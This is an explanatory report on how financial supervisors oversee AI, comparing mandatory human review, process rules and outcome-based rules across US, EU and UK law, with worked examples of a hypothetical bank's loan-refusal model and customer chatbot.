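# Mandatory human review and outcome-based rules for AI in financial supervision

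## What are financial supervisors choosing between?

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must now decide how to oversee the artificial intelligence (AI) that these firms use to score loan applicants, detect fraud, handle insurance claims, trade securities and answer customers. The two main approaches are to require a person to check or approve an AI system's decisions, and to hold the firm responsible for results while letting it choose its own controls. Countries favor different approaches, and a bank that lends in several countries has to satisfy each one's rules.

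### What a supervisor can insist on

Supervisors oversee firms without running them. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* compares the US central bank's examiners to referees, who keep a game fair and safe without playing in it. Examiners try to understand what a bank does, what could go wrong, how well the bank manages those risks, and whether it has the money and managers to cope. If it falls short, they require corrective action. Most of this work happens in examinations. According to the San Francisco Fed, examiners choose what to look at mainly by a bank's known and potential risks, and give the bank a written assessment. The Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025) lists fair access to credit among the purposes of an examination, along with soundness and compliance with the law.

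How forcefully a supervisor can press a demand depends on whether it comes from law or guidance. Statutes, and the regulations that agencies issue under them, bind banks, and a breach can bring penalties. Guidance describes practices that an authority considers sound. It creates supervisory expectations, which are not law but which supervisors consider when judging a firm. The United States distinguishes sharply between the two. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirmed in its *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) that guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it. Examiners have to point to something that could weaken the bank, harm consumers or break a law. If guidance recommended that an officer look at every refused loan, for example, an examiner who found no such officer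 would still have to explain what damage the gap might do.

Examination findings are harder to classify. One common kind is the Matter Requiring Attention, a written notice of a problem that examiners want the bank to fix. These notices are informal and non-binding, but the American Action Forum, a US think tank, argues that they often work as de facto mandates. That is plausible, because the same agency will conduct the next examination and can escalate its warnings.

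The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, narrowed the grounds for these findings in a joint rule issued on 27 August 2026 and effective 2 November. According to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice is now "unsafe or unsound" if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has caused, or is likely to cause, material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) also wants examiners to rank material financial risks above concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

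### Three types of rule and one refused loan

Rules differ in what they require as well as in how binding they are. A prescriptive rule specifies a step the firm must take, such as having a person approve each loan refusal. A process rule requires the firm to plan, document and test its own controls; scholars call this management-based regulation. An outcome-based rule specifies a result the firm must achieve or avoid and lets the firm choose the method.

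A hypothetical bank illustrates the differences. It receives 10,000 consumer loan applications a month. A model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 10 percent, which leads to 3,000 refusals a month. One of the refused applicants is a self-employed plasterer with an irregular income, whose chance of default the model estimates at 14 percent.

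Suppose first that an officer must approve every refusal, so the model's output is only a recommendation. The officer opens the plasterer's file, reads the score and any reasons given, perhaps asks for two years of tax returns, and either confirms the refusal or overrides it (an override is a person's rejection or change of an AI output). At ten minutes a file, the bank needs 500 hours of officers' time a month, or a little over three full-time staff. An examiner can check compliance by pulling files and looking for signatures. The rule doesn't cover the 7,000 approvals, some of which will be bad loans, and a signature satisfies it whether or not the refusal was right.

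Under a process rule, nobody has to open the plasterer's file. The bank has to write down what the model is for and what data it uses, and assess its materiality, which means how much harm the bank or its customers would suffer if the model went wrong. It has to test the model before launch and keep testing afterwards. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, describes the usual steps in its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They include testing on data that the developers did not use in training, checking whether the data or the model has drifted, and assigning staff to try to break the system. Say the bank tests by occupation and finds that, among the self-employed applicants who got loans, the model predicted that 8 percent would default but only 4 percent did. It must then retrain the model,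 adjust the scores, or send self-employed applicants to an officer until it has a better fix. Whether the plasterer gets her loan depends on whether anyone thought to run that test. The examiner reads the test reports and checks whether the bank did what its own plan required.

Now suppose that the bank must keep wrongful refusals and unfair disparities low. It may use an officer, a better model, a simpler scorecard or a second look at borderline cases, and the supervisor does not mind which. But the bank has to measure its errors, and here it meets an awkward fact about lending: a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so no record exists of who would have done so. One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people whom the model refused. (The Financial Stability Board mentions another, which is to compare the model's output with that of a different model built on other data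 or methods.)

Suppose that 6,000 of the applicants are men and 4,000 are women, and that the model refuses 1,500 of each. The refusal rate is then 25 percent for men and 37.5 percent for women. That gap alone does not show whether the treatment is unfair, because the groups might differ in their ability to repay. To test this, the bank lends to 150 of the refused men and 150 of the refused women. Thirty of the men (20 percent) and twelve of the women (8 percent) default. The women's default rate is within the bank's own 10 percent limit, so the model has been overstating the refused women's risk, and the bank has broken the rule even if it documented its work carefully.

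An outcome-based rule also requires someone to define a wrongful refusal, say which disparities count as unfair, and set a level that counts as low. Because that level is above zero, a bank that meets the target may still have refused the plasterer wrongly.

Few authorities write rules of only one type. The new US definition of an unsafe or unsound practice has one part about conduct (departure from prudent standards) and another about results (material harm to the bank). According to the Federal Reserve, rules create clear requirements but cannot anticipate every risk, so supervisors also assess a bank's general ability to manage risk. Rules that require an officer to approve refusals usually also require firms to train the officer and keep records, which are process requirements. Outcome-based rules need some process requirements too, because a firm that kept no data on its refusals could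 not show that it had few bad ones.

*AI in financial services* (2026), a review of the British position by the law firm Freshfields, contrasts UK regulators' technology-neutral approach with the European Union's approach. In the UK, the same duties apply whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes the decision. The European Union has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, which treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use and attaches extra duties to it.

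### What "human oversight" can mean

The phrase "a human must oversee the system" covers many arrangements, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has classified them. The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

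The FSB published its AI practices as a draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. Four of the twelve practices concern the governance of the whole organisation, such as the board's responsibility for AI strategy. The other eight concern managing a particular AI system over its life, including data quality, explainability, performance testing, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final practices are voluntary and are not binding international standards. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks.

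Voluntary practices can still affect firms and supervisors. In the draft, the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisory practice. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to make sure that nobody turns the practices and their case studies into prescriptive rules. GFMA represents large financial firms that would have to follow such rules, so its preference is unsurprising.

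In its June draft, the FSB describes six common forms of human oversight. The examples below are the FSB's, except that for human-in-command it mentions only highly autonomous AI such as agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human input). The last column applies each form to the invented bank.

| Form | What people do | Example in finance | The bank's loan refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
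| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each AI decision before it takes effect | Staff approve a health insurance claim | An officer signs each of the 3,000 refusals |
| AI-in-the-loop | Keep control, with AI helping them to watch | Staff respond to alerts from an AI monitor | A monitoring tool flags a jump in refusals of self-employed people, and an analyst investigates |
| Human-on-the-loop | Let the AI act, and step in periodically or on an alert | A chatbot handles routine queries, and a human agent takes over when a customer seems frustrated | The model decides clear cases alone and passes those near the 10 percent line to an officer |
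| Human-in-command | Set the AI's limits and degree of autonomy without reviewing single decisions | Managers let an AI agent make payments only below a set value | A committee lets the model refuse small loans and keeps it away from mortgages |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the system | A trading firm disables its trading algorithm | The head of lending turns the model off after a faulty update, and officers take over |
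| Contestability | Hear appeals against AI outputs and put errors right | A customer who suspects bias appeals against a loan denial | The plasterer appeals and sends in her tax returns |

These forms act at different moments, so a bank can combine them. An officer in the loop can stop a bad refusal before the plasterer hears of it. An appeal can reverse it afterwards, if she knows she can appeal and has the patience to do so. A kill switch does not help in her single case, but it lets the bank shut the model off when an update goes wrong overnight and the model starts refusing everyone.

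They also differ greatly in staff time. Human-in-the-loop takes the bank 500 hours a month. If only one refusal in ten lies near the 10 percent line, human-on-the-loop takes 50. The officer might then not see the plasterer's case, at 14 percent. This is a weakness of review by exception, which misses cases where the model's estimate is wrong but not close to the line.

The FSB tells firms to choose among the forms of human oversight based on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each AI use, and on what is feasible and lawful. It suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and expects firms to rely more on AI-in-the-loop as they use more AI systems. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version goes further than the draft on agents, with risk-based triggers for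 seeking a person's approval.

Any of the six can be a formality. The draft's test is whether the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For the loan officer, ability means seeing why the model scored the plasterer at 14 percent and knowing where the model tends to fail. Authority means being allowed to lend against its advice. Of the three, a bank can most easily weaken incentive without noticing, for instance by paying officers for each file they close, or by blaming them for a default after an override but never for a wrongful refusal.

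A particular concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers have tested in experiments on financial decisions. The FSB draft lists ways firms can guard against it, including rewarding high-quality reviews, having the system display how confident it is, and tracking how often people override it. An officer who never overrides the system may be approving its output without checking it, while constant overrides may mean the model is very inaccurate.

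Override counts can be hard to interpret, though. If the bank's officers confirm all 3,000 refusals, the model may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading the files. The bank could find out by secretly adding to the queue some files that it knows deserve approval, and counting how many the officers approve.

### The reasons for each approach

Supporters of mandatory review argue first that it gives firms certainty. A bank that must have an officer approve each refusal knows before launch what it has to do, and an examiner can quickly check that it has done so. Even firms that dislike prescriptive rules miss this certainty when it is absent. Freshfields reports that firms in Britain struggle to apply existing requirements to particular uses of AI and remain unsure what regulators expect, including of senior managers and the board.

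Mandatory review is also visible to the person it protects, because a named reviewer looks at an applicant's case before the decision can do harm. An outcome-based rule offers no such check on an individual case. It works on totals, and the bank learns of a bad total only after it has refused many people. Mandatory review also requires no statistical work from the supervisor, and it applies from the first day, when the bank has no results to measure.

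Those who favour outcome-based rules answer that a supervisor who prescribes a step has to guess in advance which one is right, and that the guess goes out of date. A rule written for a scorecard that an officer could read line by line may make little sense for a system that weighs thousands of variables or decides in milliseconds. If the firm chooses the method, it can replace three officers with a better test when one becomes available, and use the saved hours on the applicants whom the model handles worst. GFMA makes a similar argument when it asks for practices that are principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. It also welcomed the FSB's acknowledgement that declining to use AI carries its own risks. The FSB's example is that a firm without AI may be less able to detect fraud.

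The two kinds of rule also differ in what they hold a bank responsible for. A bank can cite 3,000 signatures as proof that it complied with a prescriptive rule, but the signatures are no defence under an outcome-based rule if the women it refused turn out to be good risks. The outcome-based rule therefore gives the bank a reason to care whether its officers read the cases they sign. Defenders of review reply that when a bank is responsible for overall results, there may be nobody responsible for an individual decision such as the plasterer's.

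Process rules appeal to supervisors who doubt that they can name the right step or measure the right result. Supervisors need only judge whether the bank has thought about its risks and followed its own plan. They can do this early, before customers lose out, and for firms of very different sizes. The usual complaint is that banks end up producing paperwork. The OCC and the FDIC had a similar complaint in mind in August, when they made policies, process and documentation a lower priority for examiners. But a supervisor who wants to know why a model refused 37.5 percent of women will still start by asking the bank for its test reports.

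## What does European Union law require of the person who oversees an AI decision?

Three laws govern human involvement when a bank in the European Union (EU) uses a model to refuse loans. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that somebody be able to understand the model, overrule it and switch it off. It does not require anybody to approve each refusal, and its duties for credit scoring start only in December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, entitles a borrower to ask for a person. So if the bank refuses the self-employed plasterer this month, her right to talk to somebody comes from data protection and consumer law, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet.

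### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and its first requirement is for whoever builds one. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy that includes the amendments of July 2026, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the builder could have foreseen. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do.

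The person overseeing the system must understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies. For the bank's loan officers, a general course on AI would hardly be enough. They would need to know, for instance, that the developers had trained the model on few self-employed borrowers, and they would need a way to see that refusals in that group had jumped since last week.

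They must also stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on, as it does for an officer who confirms refusals. This requirement is modest because Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong refusals an officer may confirm, and people can know about a bias and still have it.

The overseer must also interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 14 percent might mean that 14 in 100 similar applicants fall behind on payments within a year, or at some point during the loan. A loan officer who confuses the two will misjudge the applicant, even with the best intentions.

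The overseers must be able, "in any particular situation", to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The power to reverse matters to people whom the bank has already refused. Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. Article 14 does not define a safe state for a credit model. Presumably it means that applications wait for an officer, since refusing everyone by default whenever the model was stopped would harm applicants.

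Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 does require approval for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with an exception for police and border authorities where the law considers the check disproportionate. The EU's legislators could have written a similar rule for credit decisions but did not.

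A human-on-the-loop arrangement can therefore satisfy Article 14, provided that officers can see what the model is doing and can intervene in any single refusal. Human-in-command alone seems less likely to satisfy it, because a committee that only sets the model's limits every quarter could not override the output "in any particular situation". The wording allows some flexibility, since the overseer must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Courts have not yet ruled on how much flexibility this gives.

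### Who builds for oversight and who staffs it

The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to either build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system to make,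 or help make, decisions about them.

If a bank buys its model from a vendor and the officers' screen shows only a score and an "accept" button, the failure is the vendor's, because nobody could interpret or override a result from that screen. If the screen is adequate but the bank allows officers forty seconds a file, or requires a manager's signature for every override, the failure is the bank's, because its officers lack support or authority. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties. A bank that buys a model may also have both if it changes the model substantially, puts its own name on it, or uses a tool that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose.

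Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. It does not specify a minimum number of overseers, the time to spend on each file or an expected rate of overrides. The oversight requirements are mostly process rules.

If a financial firm complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats its duty to monitor the system as met. The firm must still assign competent people, like everyone else.

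### Which financial uses are high-risk

Two of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act directly concern financial services. One is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and the other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The worry is that a biased model could shut people out of services they need.

The scope of these entries is less clear than it looks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published for comment in May 2026, sets out the Commission's interpretation of them, and its help page *Essential Services* gives examples. The table follows that interpretation, except for its last row, which comes from the preamble to the Act as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it.

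| Use of AI | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Decides access to an essential service |
| A credit agency's score that a lender buys | Yes | The lender need not run the system itself |
| Scoring people only for travel or leisure loans | No | Not an essential service |
| Setting an interest rate in a separate system | No | Pricing alone is not on the list, but a combined scoring and pricing system is covered |
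| Assessing a company's balance sheet | No | A company is not a natural person |
| Spotting forged income statements | No | Exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Screening for money laundering | No | Unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Accepting or pricing life insurance | Yes | Risk assessment of an individual |
| Checking a health insurance claim | No | Neither risk assessment nor pricing |
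| Calculating a bank's capital requirements | No | Prudential purpose |

The fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the tool's main intended use. The Commission would then keep the tool outside the high-risk class even if its output later feeds into a creditworthiness assessment. If a fraud detector wrongly flags the plasterer's tax return as a forgery, she may lose the loan just as she would with a bad score, but Article 14 would not apply to the detector.

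A firm cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer because, the Commission argues, the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Act does let providers exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the extent of human involvement can help to prove that a task qualifies. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, and a credit score that predicts a person's behaviour from personal data is a clear case of profiling.

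All this is provisional. The European Commission notes in the general part of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties start and who enforces them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators reasoned that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good cause, because technical standards were late and some countries had not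 set up their enforcement authorities.

The amended Act also exempts systems that a provider has put on the market or into service before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could thus run it for years without meeting Article 14 if it makes no significant design changes. Credit models need regular retraining, however, and neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it settles whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. I expect banks and supervisors to disagree about this.

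Since February 2025, firms have had to address their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus softened the wording, so firms must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An overseer under Article 26, however, will have to be competent.

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authority that already supervises a bank, insurer or other financial firm will also enforce the Act for the firm's high-risk AI systems that are directly connected with its financial services. A member state may name another authority if it ensures coordination. The Commission's AI Office gained exclusive powers over some systems in July, but these exclude financial institutions' systems that fall under Article 74. Supervisors get full access to the provider's documentation and training data, and to source code if everything else proves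 insufficient. Those that oversee banks within the euro area's joint supervision should pass any relevant information to the European Central Bank. The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's or deployer's duties, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must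 at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. Article 22 would still apply to the bank if an officer signed 3,000 refusals without opening the files.

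It is harder to tell who made a decision when one company produces the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice considered this question in a German case. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

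The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the bank took a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the bank, which would, generally would not have the information.

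The test is how much the score influences the decision in practice, whoever's name is on the refusal letter. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A lender that refuses nearly everybody below a cut-off is clearly covered, while one that treats the score as one item among many probably is not. The ruling was about agencies, and the Court has not ruled on decisions made inside a bank, but its reasoning seems to apply equally well there, since an officer who always follows the model adds very little to its decision.

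The Court defined this right further in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula, but it might by telling the person how different data would have changed the result.

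Article 22 of the GDPR kept its wording because the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI amended only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery. The Commission had proposed rewording the article in a separate data law bill in November 2025. That bill would turn the right into a list of conditions under which firms may use solely automated decisions, and would make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. If Parliament and the member states accept this, a lender could no longer be told that full automation is unlawful merely because its staff could make the decision. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

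### The borrower's right to ask for a person

Under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The decision need not be "solely" automated, so the right applies even when an officer has signed it.

Under the article, intervention means that the consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result. Because this is a directive, lenders face these duties through national laws,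 which member states had to pass by November 2025 and apply a year later. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages, so mortgage applicants still depend mainly on the GDPR.

This comes closer to a prescriptive rule than anything in Article 14, but it takes effect only when the borrower asks, which limits the staff time it requires. If one in twenty of the bank's 3,000 refused applicants requests a review and each review takes half an hour, officers spend 75 hours a month on reviews, compared with 500 hours for signing every refusal. They can also spend three times as long on each file. However, the other 2,850 refusals go unexamined, and some of them may be wrong even though the applicants did not complain.

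### What the banking and insurance authorities want

Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for the EU's banks, have asked for more than the AI Act does. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said in May 2026 that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not just at the end (Bloomberg, published in The Business Times as *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*). Her colleague Alain Otaegui said the technology to fully automate customer identity checks already exists, but banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" in those checks and in fraud detection.

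The AI Act does not classify fraud detection as high-risk. EBA officials still want a person involved, partly because of false positives, where the system flags honest customers. Their statements, made in an interview, create no legal duty. They do give some indication of how supervisors will use their discretion, since the EBA has been discussing this issue with the national authorities that will enforce the Act. The timing of the interview also reflects job cuts at banks. In the same week, Standard Chartered announced that it would cut more than 15 percent of its corporate function roles by 2030, and HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI would shrink its middle and back offices. A bank cannot keep checking results at many points if the staff who would check them have left.

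The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers' use of AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as AI for motor insurance pricing or claims handling. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies, without creating new duties. EIOPA asks insurers to assess the risk of each use and scale their controls accordingly. These controls include human oversight, fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explainability and security, and the insurer's board remains responsible for all of them. An insurer could comply without anyone approving individual claims, provided that it can justify the arrangement.

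### Protection or paperwork?

The first reason to let people appeal to a human is that they may have relevant information the model lacks. The plasterer may know that her income fell last year because she broke her wrist and has since recovered. The application form has no field for this, so even a better model would not receive the fact, but she can tell a human reviewer. The right to contest a refusal also forces the lender to state its reasons, which the applicant, or any court or equality body that takes up her case, can then test for discrimination. Article 14 applies at an earlier stage, ensuring that the officer who hears her appeal can overrule the system.

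One objection is that a firm can meet such duties on paper. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 demands a capability, which a regulator cannot observe directly. The regulator can observe that the bank appointed and trained an overseer, but that is a poor proxy. In one experiment that Bauer cites, 45.5 percent of the mistakes that 40 clinicians made with AI help came from automation bias. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has a commercial interest in oversight that clients can certify, but the argument does not depend on that interest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly notes that there is no settled standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, so compliance tests will be complex to design.

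I think the objection is strong against the law's requirements on competence and awareness, where a training certificate may be all an examiner sees. It is weaker against the requirement on authority, because an examiner can ask whether officers ever override the model, whether they need permission, and what happens to them when an overridden loan goes bad. It is weaker still against Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, because the borrower receives the explanation and can tell whether anyone considered her wrist. A lender can still politely refuse every complainant a second time, but complainants would be paying attention to how it handled their cases.

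The SCHUFA case suggests how an authority might look beyond formal roles to what people do in practice. Formally, the lender made the decision and the credit agency only supplied information, but the judges relied on a finding about what lenders did when a score was low. A supervisor could similarly examine how a bank's officers respond to an AI system's output, using the logs that Article 26 will require the bank to keep. This would work only if the system records overrides, which Article 14 does not expressly require.

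## How does the United Kingdom supervise AI by its outcomes?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its financial regulators have chosen to apply three existing instruments rather than write their own AI rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes a named executive answerable for each part of a firm's business. SS1/23, a set of principles on model risk management, covers how a bank should test and control the models it relies on. A bank can comply with all three without having anyone approve an AI decision before it takes effect. But British customers have a right to human intervention in some cases under data protection law, which Parliament loosened in 2025.

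Two authorities share this supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and wrote the Consumer Duty. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers and wrote SS1/23. Both enforce the Senior Managers Regime.

### A chatbot and a bereaved customer

Suppose the hypothetical bank lends in Britain and has bought a chatbot to answer borrowers' questions. A woman whose husband died in the spring has fallen behind on her loan, and she asks the chatbot what happens if she misses another payment. It correctly tells her the late fee and sends a link to a form for changing the payment date. It doesn't mention that the bank has a team who can pause payments for bereaved customers, and it doesn't pass her to anyone. She misses two more payments and ends up with more fees and a damaged credit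 record.

Everything the chatbot wrote was true, so the bank would not have broken a rule requiring accurate answers. It also would not have broken a rule requiring an officer to approve every loan refusal, because the chatbot did not refuse any loans.

The Consumer Duty applies to the widow's case. Since July 2023, it has required firms selling products to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. It also sets outcomes for four areas: products, price, customers' understanding, and support. The widow's trouble falls mainly under support, and the harm was foreseeable, since any lender knows that some of its borrowers will lose a partner or a job. The Duty applies even though a machine wrote the replies. In *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), the law firm TLT advises insurers with chatbots that the Duty covers automated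 decisions just as it covers human ones.

A single bad conversation would not prove a breach, however. The FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm would reasonably do, and it accepts that some customers will still have poor outcomes. Its supervisors would want to know how bereaved customers fare in general. The bank should have this information, because the Duty requires firms to monitor their customers' outcomes, check whether any group does worse than others, and report the findings to the board at least once a year. The widow cannot sue for a breach of the Duty, but she can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes by what it considers fair and reasonable.

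Under the Senior Managers Regime, the case also involves an executive, probably the one in charge of retail lending or customer service. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, firms record each senior manager's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities and apply to the FCA for approval of the appointment, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. To hold the executive liable for the chatbot's failure to help the widow, the regulator would have to show that the bank broke a rule in the executive's area and that the executive did not do what someone in that job could reasonably have done. The executive would have a good defence if they had asked before launch how the chatbot handled bereaved customers and read the monthly figures afterwards, but not if they had relied on the vendor's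 sales presentation. The FCA's recent guidance on AI agents leaves responsibility with the firm and its senior managers even when a supplier built the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

Mills thinks personal liability would be especially useful if firms race each other to automate. A firm that expects large profits may treat fines as a cost of doing business, but its executives are less likely to accept damage to their own careers.

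SS1/23 applies earlier in the chatbot's life. It took effect in May 2024 as a supervisory expectation for banks and building societies that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Insurers and many smaller lenders fall outside it. Under its five principles, a bank should keep a list of its models and rank them by risk, govern them under an accountable senior manager, develop and use them soundly, have independent staff validate them, and have measures ready for when a model performs badly.

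A bank that ranks its models mainly by the money at stake may put a chatbot near the bottom of the list, where it gets only light testing, and this could leave the widow less protected. Validation is difficult too. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at its late 2025 roundtables doubted that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs could last as generative AI spread. They wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of the whole system. For the chatbot, validators might write 300 messages from imagined customers in serious trouble and count how many the chatbot passes to a person. If it passed on 210, or 70 percent, the validators would find no figure in SS1/23 for judging whether that was enough.

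### The FCA's examples from October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA tried to make its expectations more concrete by publishing observations on good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces the publication to a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The observations cover tools that firms build, buy, or find embedded in other software, and they create no new rules.

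The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a case similar to the widow's, in which a firm kept a live list of vulnerability signals. Its chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need extra support from human advisers. "My husband died in the spring" would presumably be on any such list, but the list only helps if the chatbot recognises the signal when a customer words it differently. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned firms against relying on language models to detect vulnerability without proper testing and safeguards. The FCA criticised inflexible automated journeys that created barriers for vulnerable customers.

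A second firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) contrasts this firm with others that assumed their AI's output was clear and never checked whether different groups understood it. Of the cases the law firms have described, this firm's test comes nearest to measuring an outcome, but customers who find a letter clearer may not have understood it or had their complaint settled fairly.

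Most of the failures were organisational. Some firms launched AI tools before setting up governance. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision, and the arrangements the firms added later left gaps in accountability. Another firm avoided this by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch.

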